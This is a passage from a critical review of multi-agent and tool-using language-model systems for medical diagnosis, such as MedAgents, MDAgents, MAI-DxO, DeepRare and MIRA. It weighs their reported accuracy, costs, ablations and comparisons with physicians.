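The base model first chooses which specialties a question needs, usually five for the question and two for the answer options. Each question expert writes its own analysis. The option experts read those analyses and assess the options, and another call to the model condenses everything into a report. Every expert then votes yes or no on the report. Those who vote no propose changes, the model revises the report, and the experts vote again, until all approve or they have tried five times. In a final call, the model uses the report to choose an answer.

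This design makes it harder for one early opinion to sway the whole panel, because the question experts write their analyses before they see anyone else's. It also needs a lot of computation. Even if every expert approves the first draft, a question takes 18 calls to the model: two to choose the experts, seven for the analyses, one for the summary, seven for the votes and one for the answer.

With GPT-4, MedAgents averaged 86.7% over nine sets of questions, most of them medical exams, compared with 80.8% for chain of thought and 83.0% for self-consistency. But self-consistency had only five attempts at each question, and it reached 85.4% when the prompt included worked examples, which MedAgents did not have.

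Tang and colleagues also added the stages of the system one at a time and measured accuracy on MedQA, the board-exam questions:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49% |
| Chain of thought | 55% |
| With separate expert analyses | 62% |
| With the summary report as well | 65% |
| With voting and revision as well | 67% |

Most of the gain over chain of thought came before any expert responded to the report. Voting and revision, the last stage and the one closest to a discussion, added two points. All five scores are whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 100 questions. If so, those two points are two more correct answers, too few to show that the stage helps.

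The researchers also examined 40 of the system's wrong answers by hand. They attributed 77% of the errors to medical knowledge that the model either lacked or misapplied. A panel of copies of the model might correct misapplied knowledge, but it could not supply knowledge the model lacked.

### MDAgents: a team only when the case needs one

MedAgents assembles a panel for every question, even an easy one. MDAgents, the system of Kim and colleagues, first has a moderator agent rate the question's complexity, and the rating determines who answers it:

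- **Low complexity:** a single agent, in the role of a primary care doctor, answers alone.
- **Moderate complexity:** a team of specialists discusses the question for a limited number of rounds. If they disagree, the moderator reviews the discussion and gives each of them feedback.
- **High complexity:** several teams work in sequence, from initial assessment to final review, and each passes a written report to the next.

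For the two higher levels, a separate decision-making agent reads the discussion or the reports and gives the answer.

Kim and colleagues compared MDAgents with single-agent and other group methods on ten benchmarks, mostly using GPT-4. MDAgents had the best score on seven. On artificial patients from DDXPlus, for example, it scored 77.9%, compared with 72.7% for the best single-agent method and 68.4% for the best of the other group methods.

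The main weakness is sample size. Each benchmark contributed only 50 questions, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 67% to 89%. The researchers ran everything three times, but repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty from having so few questions.

They also re-ran MedAgents, which scored 79.1% on MedQA, below the 83.9% for self-consistency with worked examples. Tang and colleagues had found MedAgents slightly ahead of that version of self-consistency, by 83.7% to 82.9%. The samples were too small for either result to show which method is better.

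Kim and colleagues tested the complexity check by switching it off and sending every text question to the same arrangement. The single agent scored 64.2%, the discussion team 71.6% and the sequence of teams 65.8%, compared with 81.2% when the check was on. The sequence of teams, the most elaborate arrangement, was therefore hardly better than one agent, and most of the benefit seems to come from matching each question to the right arrangement. The comparison is imperfect because the single agent's prompt included three worked examples and the teams' prompts included none.

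Adding agents did not steadily raise accuracy either. MDAgents was most accurate with three agents, averaging 9.3 model calls per question, while MedAgents used 20.3 calls with five agents.

A related system, *RareAgents* (2024), recruits a team of agents for rare diseases. An attending-physician agent picks specialists from a fixed pool. Each agent also has a memory of similar cases and access to diagnostic tools, so the system's overall score can't show the effect of discussion alone.

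### Why might a discussion help?

Developers of these systems give four reasons for using discussion: a panel considers more diseases, its members correct one another, their roles bring different viewpoints, and a supervisor keeps the discussion on track. MAC's comparison with plain GPT-4 cannot separate these effects, because MAC differs from a single reply in all four ways and also writes far more text. Its comparisons with the other prompting methods provide more evidence about the first two.

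At the first visit, MAC's list of possible diagnoses included the right disease 13.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4's. MAC also seems to have been better at choosing the right disease from its list. When the right disease was on the list, MAC ranked it as the most likely diagnosis about 71% of the time, compared with about 57% for GPT-4, assuming that every correct first choice was also on the list.

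Both improvements could occur without conversation. Several separate answers from one model would cover more diseases than a single answer, and a vote among them would help with the choice. Self-consistency, which works this way, came within five patients of MAC. A longer list is also more likely to contain the right disease by chance, so the gain in list accuracy could partly reflect how many diseases each system named.

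The closest control for error correction in MAC's experiments is self-refine, in which the model criticises its own work. If models overlook their own mistakes but catch those of other agents, MAC should clearly outperform self-refine. It scored 2.1 points higher, a difference of about six patients, which is weak evidence for that idea.

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, a 2024 simulation study, reports much larger corrections. The researchers used 15 published cases in which a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression, had played a part, and one case from a doctor's own experience. They ran each of three versions of a panel five times on every case. The agent that spoke first gave the wrong diagnosis every time. After discussion, the best version was right in 61 of its 80 runs, or 76%. Human doctors' final answers were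 right 48% of the time.

This shows that a panel can abandon a wrong first answer, at least on cases selected because someone had made a mistake. But when every discussion starts from a wrong answer, changing it can only help or make no difference, so the study could not show how often a panel would abandon a correct diagnosis. On ordinary cases, where the first answer is often right, discussion would help less overall and could even reduce accuracy.

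MedAgents tests role diversity more directly. With GPT-3.5, six experts from different specialties scored 64.1% on MedQA, compared with 59.2% for six from the same specialty. Both groups had the same number of agents, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference. On MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, the gap was only 1.2 points. Diverse roles may therefore help on some kinds of question, perhaps because a prompt about cardiology leads the model to consider facts that a prompt about surgery would not.

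*CARE-AD*, a 2025 system that predicts Alzheimer's disease from patients' clinical notes, provides similar evidence but is harder to interpret. With five specialist roles, it was 53% accurate ten years before diagnosis. Accuracy fell to 50% without the neurologist and 49% without the psychiatrist, and removing any of the other roles also lowered it. However, each removal took away an analysis as well as a viewpoint, and a second neurologist might have filled the gap equally well. When the researchers had the same specialists hold a multi-round conversation, they needed at least 12 model calls to match the original system, which used less computation. In this task, the specialists' separate views seem to have been useful, but having them talk to one another added nothing.

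MAC's comparisons provide little evidence about supervision, because they compare a panel with a supervisor to methods that have neither. MDAgents provides better evidence. Its average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 77.6% with the moderator's review, to 75.2% with the MedRAG toolkit's literature search, and to 80.3% with both. (Kim and colleagues describe the last figure as an improvement of 11.8%, which is relative to the starting score. The increase is 8.5 percentage points.) The moderator's review also adds model calls and another chance to revise, so a single agent told to check its work might gain some of the same benefit.

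Newer models also produce better work when they combine opinions from several specialist roles. Bokov and colleagues had eight models write second opinions on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model answered separately in each role, then merged the answers into one report through rounds of review. A model judge calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the final reports higher than the main specialist's opinions on all five measures that applied to both. The largest gains were in prioritizing the patient's problems, sticking to the facts of the case, and reasoning coherently.

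This is good evidence that the whole process improves a written opinion. It does not show how much the discussion contributed, because the final report drew on several opinions and had been revised, while the single specialist's opinion had neither advantage. The scores also measure the quality of the report, which can improve without any change in the diagnosis.

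## The case for letting the system gather information

Most of the panels in the previous section worked from a description written by someone else. If that description leaves out the sodium level of the tired man with dark skin, four doctor agents can discuss the case for 13 turns and still not have it. If diagnosis fails mainly because the system lacks the right information about the patient, then choosing questions, tests and specialist tools well should improve it. MAC's results give this view some support, since adding later test results improved on plain GPT-4 slightly more than using the panel did.

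A test is worth ordering if its result would change the differential diagnosis. Suppose a system considers Addison's disease and haemochromatosis equally likely for the tired man, and suppose (with invented figures) that sodium is low in 80% of patients with Addison's disease and 5% of those with haemochromatosis. If the man's sodium turns out to be low, the probability of Addison's disease becomes:

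(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.94

If his sodium is normal, the probability falls to about 17%. Asking how tired he feels would leave it near 50%, because both diseases cause tiredness. A body scan might also distinguish the two diseases, but it costs far more than a blood test and would add little once the sodium result is known.

### How Microsoft's benchmark prices a diagnosis

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft use simulated encounters to measure directly how well a system gathers information. In one of the 304 cases in their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, the system is initially told only that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils that have not improved with antibiotics. A gatekeeper model, OpenAI's o4-mini, supplies the other findings on request but does not interpret them.

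To price the tests, another language model translates each order into the billing codes that American hospitals use. The benchmark then looks up those codes in a 2023 price list from one large US health system. This works for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimates the price of the rest. Each visit costs $300, regardless of how many questions the system asks, and ends when the system orders a test. This rewards a system for questioning the patient before ordering tests.

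The researchers use price partly as a stand-in for other burdens on the patient, but they acknowledge that it is a rough one because it leaves out pain, risk and waiting time. Their benchmark also contains no healthy patients. Searching for a rare disease succeeds much more often on this benchmark than it would in an ordinary clinic, and the scores don't measure how many false alarms such searches would cause.

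### One model in five roles

Microsoft's own system for the benchmark is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. A single base model plays five doctors:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after every finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it.
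- **Dr. Stewardship** argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis, which it does only when its confidence passes a set threshold. If it asks questions or orders tests, the gatekeeper's reply goes back to the panel and the next round begins. Much of the panel's debate is about what to find out next, whereas MAC's doctor agents debate which disease the patient has.

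The system comes in several versions. In one, the panel has a budget and sees the estimated price of an order in time to cancel it. Another has no budget. The most expensive version, the ensemble, runs several panels separately on the same patient, and a further panel chooses among their diagnoses. Its cost covers the tests ordered by all the panels, adjusted for duplicates.

### Accuracy and cost

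| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3 as the base model, the panel mainly saves money. The version with a budget solved about four more of the 304 cases than o3 alone and spent 69% less. Without a budget, the panel solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, but the difference is not statistically significant. The ensemble's lead of about 21 cases is significant, but the ensemble costs nearly as much as o3 alone. It also benefits both from making several attempts at each case and from collecting more test results than any one panel would.

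Some of the saving may come from instructions to limit costs rather than from the panel itself. The single models were told to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost, while MAI-DxO had a role devoted to saving money. Adding a sentence about cost to o3's prompt might have cut its bill considerably, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, although the researchers had developed it mainly on GPT-4.1. Weaker models gained the most. The version without a budget produced significant gains for every model except o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that already did well. Costs fell sharply even for those two.

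The single models could put the same requests to the same gatekeeper, so better access to information cannot explain these 11 points. The panel must have chosen its requests better, reasoned better about the replies, or gained from the extra computation. Nori and colleagues favour the first two explanations, based on cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital in its first round and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

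This example shows how a good question can replace an expensive test, but the researchers picked the example from many. It also doesn't show that five roles were necessary. Instructing a single copy of o3 to track three diagnoses, try to disprove the leading one and consider the price might have produced the same question. Comparing MAI-DxO with a bare prompt tests the combined effect of the instructions and the panel.

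Varying the budget gives cleaner evidence that information itself matters. When Nori and colleagues lowered the spending limit, accuracy fell, even though the model and the panel stayed the same. Single models that spent more also tended to be more accurate, but that pattern is harder to interpret because a stronger model may both order more tests and use the results better.

### How fair was the comparison with physicians?

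Microsoft's main finding was that MAI-DxO diagnosed these cases four times as accurately as experienced physicians. The 21 physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same gatekeeper through a text chat, without search engines, language models or other online medical sources, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The best physician solved 41% of the cases.

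Doctors don't work alone from memory. A family doctor with a baffling patient looks things up, asks a colleague and refers the patient to a specialist. The cases come from a series that the *New England Journal of Medicine* selects for difficulty and teaching value, so a generalist without that help is close to the weakest human comparison available.

Nori and colleagues reply that the original articles are online, so physicians could have found the answers by searching. Search engines also show AI-written summaries, so the test would have partly measured language models instead of physicians. Nori and colleagues recruited generalists because the cases span all of medicine, and they call the result a first approximation. They also ask whether such a system should be compared with a single doctor or a hospital's whole team.

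The researchers had a sound reason to ban search engines, but a printed textbook or a conversation with a colleague would not have carried the same risk. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often such patients get the right diagnosis in practice. The choice of cases did not make the comparison unfair. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, which the researchers had kept aside until the system was finished, and the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

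### DeepRare: one model with many specialist tools

MAI-DxO gathers facts about the patient. DeepRare, a system for rare diseases, mostly gathers facts about diseases and about other patients. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe it as a multi-agent system with more than 40 tools. (They are a different team from the one behind the MedRAG copilot.) It can start from a written description, from genetic data, or from terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormal features. A diagnosis proceeds as follows:

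1. If the description is in ordinary prose, a language model converts it into the standard terms.
2. One agent searches the web, PubMed and databases of rare diseases. Another looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 past cases.
3. Two older diagnostic programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, each suggest up to five diseases. A language model adds five of its own.
4. If the patient's genes have been sequenced, a program called Exomiser ranks the genetic variants that might explain the illness.
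5. The central host, a language model with a memory of everything collected so far, drafts a ranked list of diseases.
6. In the self-check, the system searches for more information on each disease in the draft, and the host keeps the disease or rules it out. If the host rules out all of them, the process starts again with a wider search.
7. The host writes an explanation for each remaining disease, with links to its sources.

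Each DeepRare agent does one job and passes the result to the host without debating the other agents, so the system resembles a single doctor with several assistants more than a panel. Its website can also ask the patient follow-up questions, but the researchers had no suitable data for testing that feature.

### How much did DeepRare gain?

DeepRare's average Recall@1 over seven public test sets was 57.18%. The next best method, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, reached 33.39%, a gap of 23.79 points. But each set counts equally in that average, so one with 40 patients has as much influence as one with 2,283. If every patient counts equally, DeepRare scores about 44% and the best alternative, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 29%, which is still a large gap of roughly 15 points.

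DeepRare's default host is DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Comparing the two on each test set, including a private one from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, shows how much the gain depends on the source of the cases:

| Test set | Source of the cases | Patients | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Published papers | 40 | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| LIRICAL | Published papers | 370 | 33.2% | 56.0% |
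| DDD | Published papers | 2,283 | 34.0% | 43.0% |
| RAMEDIS | Reports uploaded by researchers | 624 | 40.1% | 72.6% |
| MyGene2 | Reports uploaded by patients | 146 | 20.8% | 72.6% |
| HMS | Hospital in Germany | 88 | 42.1% | 57.0% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | Hospital in the US | 1,875 | 14.6% | 29.2% |
| Xinhua | Hospital in China | 975 | 42.4% | 58.3% |

DeepRare gained about 15 points over its base model on all three hospital sets. The gains of more than 30 points all come from smaller collections of published or uploaded cases. A system that searches the web and PubMed could sometimes find the report such a case came from. The researchers removed identical cases from the case bank, but near-copies or cases from affected siblings could remain. The hospital figures are therefore probably the better guide to what DeepRare adds, and 15 points is still a substantial gain.

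A language model, GPT-4o, did the marking. Zhao, Wu and colleagues had eight specialists check its marking of 240 cases, and the specialists agreed with it on 88%. In most of the other cases the specialists marked more generously than the model, so lenient marking is unlikely to explain the results.

### Which parts of DeepRare matter?

The researchers first tried five language models as the host and found only small differences, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on one set. They then compared each model alone with the full system built around it, and every model gained between 20 and 30 points. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 26.1% to 54.7% on average over five public sets. Most of DeepRare's gain therefore seems to come from the system around the model.

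The component ablation used GPT-4o on the RareBench cases (the MME, LIRICAL, RAMEDIS and HMS sets) and measured the gain over plain GPT-4o from three modules: the search for similar patients, the search for medical knowledge, and the self-check. The search for similar patients helped a great deal when the case bank held many of them. When it held few, the other two modules accounted for more of the gain. The full system beat every partial version.

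This is good evidence that the modules complement one another, though some of the gain may come from simple lookup, as with the MedRAG copilot. Lookup is a good way to diagnose a rare disease, but it depends on a bank with enough past cases, and the rarest diseases have the fewest.

Those three modules also don't include older diagnostic programs such as PhenoBrain, which may contribute a lot. PhenoBrain's first choice was right in only 26.8% of cases on average, but its top five included the right disease in 53.1%, slightly more than for any language model alone. The host starts with this shortlist, so some of DeepRare's gain may come from putting it in a better order.

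Two other systems using the same base model help to separate the possible explanations for DeepRare's results. DeepSeek-V3 alone averaged 27.1%. Adding a standard retrieval system raised the average to 31.3%, while using the model in MDAgents, the panel system of Kim and colleagues, lowered it to 18.8%. Both systems scored well below DeepRare, which suggests that specialised tools and a large case bank matter more here than plain search or discussion.

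### The value of a genetic test

The DeepRare study's best evidence that patient information matters comes from 330 cases with genetic sequencing data at two Chinese hospitals.

On 168 cases from Xinhua Hospital, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 39.9% when it had only the symptoms and in 69.1% when it also had the genetic data. On 162 cases from Hunan, adding genetic data raised accuracy from 33.3% to 63.6%. The system was the same both times, so the gain of about 30 percentage points came from having more information about the patient and a program that could read it.

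Exomiser alone, given the same symptoms and genetic data, scored 55.9% at Xinhua and 58.0% in Hunan. DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its tools, so its lead over Exomiser measures what the language model and the other tools add. The lead was 13.2 points at Xinhua, or 22 patients, and 5.6 points in Hunan, or nine patients. The extra information therefore improved accuracy more than the extra reasoning did. However, the choice of patients favored the extra information, because genetic testing had confirmed every diagnosis in this group. Patients whose sequencing reveals nothing would gain much less.

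Specialised programs can also beat language models that work alone. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared one such program, Exomiser, with language models on 5,213 cases. Exomiser listed the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, while the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. Newer models might narrow that gap, but they can also call Exomiser, as DeepRare does.

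### Experts' verdict on DeepRare's reasoning

Zhao, Wu and colleagues report that experts agreed with 95.4% of DeepRare's reasoning, but this figure measures only the quality of its citations. Ten rare-disease doctors reviewed 180 cases, with three specialists on each case, and judged whether each cited source was reliable and relevant to the system's diagnosis. A diagnosis can still be wrong when its sources are relevant. Most of the errors the specialists found were invented web addresses or sources unrelated to the true disease.

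An analysis of DeepRare's failures says more about its reasoning. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from the top five:

- In 82 cases, the system gave the wrong weight to the findings. It might emphasise an antibody that occurs in many diseases and neglect a very low enzyme level that points strongly to one.
- In 77, it chose a look-alike that the listed symptoms could not separate from the true disease.
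- In 31, it named a different but related disease.
- In five, it had its facts wrong, and in another five it misused the evidence it had found.

The 77 look-alike cases fit the view that diagnosis fails for lack of information, since a genetic test might have settled many of them. The 82 weighting errors do not, because the system had the deciding finding in those cases but gave it too little weight, much as GPT-4o did with the back-pain patients.

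DeepRare also beat five physicians, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital. It put the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians. The test was fairer than Microsoft's in that these physicians were specialists and could use search engines. But they had to work from the same list of standard terms as the software, without the doctor's original notes or a chance to examine the patient.

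### MIRA: a single agent in a hospital's records

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) as a single agent rather than a panel. It works inside an electronic record system isolated from any real hospital. They tested it on 574 emergency patients from a Boston hospital, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung.

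MIRA starts with the patient's main complaint, then questions a language model that plays the patient and answers from the real patient's documented history. Between questions, it can use 11 tools to request a physical examination, blood tests, cultures or scans, and to prescribe drugs, book operations and admit the patient. The record system returns the results that the hospital obtained in the first 24 hours. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, but its planning tool calls o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model.

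Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same patient agent and tests as MIRA. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of these cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of six with mixed experience, four of whom were still in training. MIRA did best on appendicitis, with 146 of 148 patients correct in the full set, and worst on pneumonia, with 72.4%.

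Two physicians had checked beforehand that each file contained enough information to make the diagnosis. Anyone who missed one had therefore either failed to request the right findings or misread them. Here MIRA and the physicians differed clearly:

| Share of cases or tests | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
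| The hospital's blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| The hospital's scans requested | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

The accuracy gap was widest for pancreatitis, where MIRA scored 95.2% and the board-certified physicians 78.6%. Doctors diagnose pancreatitis partly from the level of an enzyme in the blood, so an agent that orders more blood tests should do well on it. That would fit the information view, but the study did not test whether blood tests explain the gap.

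The main dispute in peer review was over MIRA's larger number of blood tests. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee argued that an agent which gains accuracy by ordering more tests is "not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". Ferber and colleagues answered that the extra tests were cheap, that MIRA ordered no more scans than the physicians, and that it requested only about half of the blood tests that the hospital had run. They suggest adding an agent to monitor costs, modelled on the one in MAI-DxO. The referee accepted the argument about blood tests, and it seems right for these eight conditions, but MIRA's tests weren't priced, so its results can't be compared with Microsoft's cost figures.

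The test forms may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage. Hospitals usually let a doctor order a standard group of blood tests with one click. Ferber and colleagues removed these groups to make the task harder for the agent, so the agent and the physicians had to choose from 246 separate tests. A language model can list 20 tests in a moment, while a physician has to find and tick 20 boxes. Another referee complained that the task suited an AI agent better than a human.

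The simulation could have helped MIRA in other ways. The patient agent's answers come from a summary that a doctor wrote afterward, so its account is tidier than a frightened patient's. The researchers checked all 933 conversations and found none in which the patient agent gave away the diagnosis. One referee also pointed out that the record system answered "N/A" when the hospital had never run a test. Nori and colleagues had dropped such replies because they gave hints. The physicians received the same hints, but whoever orders more tests sees more of them.

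MIRA's main results compare it with physicians rather than with GPT-4o in a simpler set-up, so they don't measure how much the tools add to the base model. Giving GPT-4o the complete file at once would show how many of MIRA's errors came from failing to request information, and repeating the physician comparison with MIRA's blood results available to both sides would show how much of its lead came from requesting more tests.

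## Side-by-side comparisons and the case that the base model matters most

Comparing a system with its own base model is informative only if the base model is tested fairly. Sceptics argue that builders often ask the base model for a single unexplained answer, then credit the system's better results to retrieval, discussion or tools. They think most reported gains would shrink if the same model had a good prompt and a few attempts, and that switching to a better base model would usually help more than building a framework around a weaker one.

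### One win, several possible causes

Suppose a plain prompt gives haemochromatosis for the tired man with dark skin, and a panel gives Addison's disease. The panel differed from the plain prompt in at least four ways. Its prompts included an instruction to consider several diseases. It called the model fifteen times instead of once. The last call included pages of earlier reasoning. A supervisor combined several opinions into one answer. Any of these could explain the different answer, so the comparison is confounded. A single model could have had most of them without a panel.

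*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind DiagnosisArena), for example, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 200 MedQA exam questions in several set-ups. The model scored 77.5% when it gave only an answer, 87.3% with chain of thought, and 89.9% with a vote among several chains of thought. MedAgents, the panel system of Tang and colleagues, scored 85.3% with the same model. That is almost eight points above the answer-only score, but below both scores the model reached by chain of thought without discussion.

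MedAgents and plain chain of thought differ by about four questions, so the panel wasn't clearly worse, but it showed no benefit beyond that of writing out the reasoning. Extra calls alone made almost no difference here, since a vote among answers without reasoning scored 77.7%.

A few worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *ConfAgents*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on samples from four sets of exam questions. On MedQA, the plain prompt scored 56.8% and took about one second per question, while MedAgents scored 78.8% and took 70 seconds. Adding examples to the plain prompt raised its score to 72.4%, still in about a second. That is a gain of 15.6 points, compared with 22 for MedAgents. On AfriMedQA, a set of African exam questions, the prompt with examples beat MedAgents by 60.9% to 57.4%.

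The model was probably not reasoning more, since its answers took no longer. The examples may have shown it what form the answer should take, in which case part of the panel's lead had little to do with medicine. Adding examples slightly lowered DeepSeek-V3's score on MedQA. The best simple prompt differs between models, so a fair comparison requires testing several.

The marking method is another possible cause. *MedMASLab* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marked the answers of several multi-agent systems under five different rules. On PubMedQA, a panel system called MDTeamGPT came first with 79.4% when a model judged the answers, but last with 0.4% when a program searched the text for an option letter in a few standard patterns. Agents often fail to give their answer in the requested format after a long discussion, so a rigid marking program can make a panel look far worse than it is.

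### Where multi-agent systems won and lost

MedAgentBoard covers four kinds of task: answering questions about text and images, rewriting research for the general public, predicting hospital patients' outcomes, and automating data analysis. It also includes conventional methods, meaning smaller models trained for one task, which papers on medical panels usually leave out.

The table gives the best result in each group for seven of the tests. The score for the two predictions is the AUROC. For deaths, the AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 50%. The score for the summaries measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary.

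| Test | Conventional method | Single language model | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MedQA) | 36.6% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| Research questions (PubMedQA) | 70.4% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Questions about pathology images | 91.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Questions about radiology images | 89.1% | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Predicting death in hospital | 94.3% | 86.0% | 82.9% |
| Predicting readmission within 30 days | 82.5% | 73.9% | 68.9% |
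| Summaries for the general public | 42.2% | 35.6% | 34.3% |

The multi-agent systems clearly beat the best single-model method on only one of these tests, the radiology questions, and the conventional method still scored 12 points higher there. The conventional models had the advantage of being trained on examples of the same task. Comparing against them is therefore a poor way to judge reasoning, but their results are still relevant to a hospital choosing a tool.

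In predicting patient deaths, switching the base model from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4o raised the score more than adding a multi-agent panel did. DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 76.9%, and ColaCare, a system that simulates a team meeting about a patient's records, raised that to 82.9% with the same model. GPT-4o alone scored 86.0%.

Agents did best at data analysis. On one hospital's records, the general-purpose agent framework OpenManus correctly completed 5 of 12 tasks that involved building a predictive model, while the single model completed 1. The agent frameworks could run their code, whereas the single model only had to write it, so the difference may come more from being able to run and correct code than from having several agents.

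None of these tasks requires a free-text diagnosis of a written case, so MedAgentBoard provides little evidence of how well a panel like MAC would do on the task it was built for. It does show that adding agents does not reliably improve a medical system.

### Hard questions and reasoning models

Easy questions may not show differences between methods, because every method gets them right. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore kept only hard questions in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*. Some of their team also built MedAgents. ICT&health's *Benchmark compares new AI reasoning for clinical decisions* (2026) reports that the study has since appeared in the journal *Patterns*.

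The researchers started with eight existing question sets and kept questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly. They also checked whether models could complete a question from its first half, a sign that the question had been in their training data. Four medical students removed questions with wrong answers or too little context, and rated how many reasoning steps a sample of the questions needed. The final set had 862 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA set but 32.2% on the hard questions drawn from it.

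The researchers then ran the same methods on several base models. These are the average scores for some of them:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 19.7% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Self-consistency | 19.4% | 25.9% | 26.3% | 32.3% |
| Self-refine | 20.8% | 27.3% | 29.2% | 32.7% |
| Several personas within one model | 20.0% | 27.9% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
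| MedAgents | 18.3% | 25.9% | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| MDAgents | 17.2% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 35.2% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models and agent frameworks complement each other. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 27.8% with a bare prompt and 35.2%, the best result in the study, with MDAgents. They suggest that agents add other lines of reasoning and catch errors that a single pass would miss.

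The table only weakly supports that conclusion. Asking o3-mini for a chain of thought already raised its score to 33.0%, so the prompt accounts for about five of the seven points. The remaining 2.2-point lead is about 19 of 862 questions, which could be due to chance. Having one model take on several personas came within a point of MDAgents. In the other seven pairings of a panel with a base model, the panel scored below chain of thought.

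AFlow, a framework that automatically searches for a good sequence of model calls, did better. It scored 29.8% with GPT-4o, 3.6 points above chain of thought, but its lead was only 0.4 points with GPT-4o-mini.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates every method's gain over a bare prompt. Questions counted as hard partly because the bare models got them wrong, and some of those mistakes were chance errors that a second attempt would correct with any method. On the MMLU-Pro questions, o3-mini rose from 15.0% to 40.3% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, a suspiciously large jump for a model that reasons before it answers anyway. Those questions account for more than half of o3-mini's average gain from chain of thought. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a hard question depends on the models they tested. Comparing a panel with chain of thought largely avoids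 the problem, because both get a fresh attempt.

The panels may also have been at a disadvantage. To keep the comparison even, the researchers limited multi-round methods to two rounds and gave multi-agent systems three roles each. MedAgents normally uses more rounds and more roles.

Agent frameworks running on GPT-4o mostly scored between 25% and 30%. The reasoning model o3-mini did about as well with no framework, at roughly a tenth of the price per question or less. These prices exclude the cost of training o3-mini to reason, which OpenAI has not published.

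### Rival frameworks on shared data

Three papers that introduce a new system also test several older systems on the same data. Each tests a different set, so together they allow a wider comparison than any one paper does.

*From Conflict to Consensus* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents MA-RAG, which uses disagreement among a model's answers to decide what to look up. It samples eight answers to a question. If they disagree, it turns the points of conflict into search queries, adds what it finds to the prompt, sorts the earlier answers by how reliable they seem, and tries again. For the tired man, a split between Addison's disease and haemochromatosis might lead to a search for which of them lowers sodium. Every retrieval method in the study searched the MedRAG toolkit's collection with the same search engine, so the comparison between them is unusually well controlled.

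*MedLA* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes each agent set out its reasoning as a tree of small arguments, each of which combines a general medical rule with a fact about the patient to reach a conclusion. Another agent marks the weak steps, and the agents compare their trees and revise them. Comparing trees should show the agents exactly where they disagree. The main test, MedDDx, requires the model to choose between diseases that are easy to confuse.

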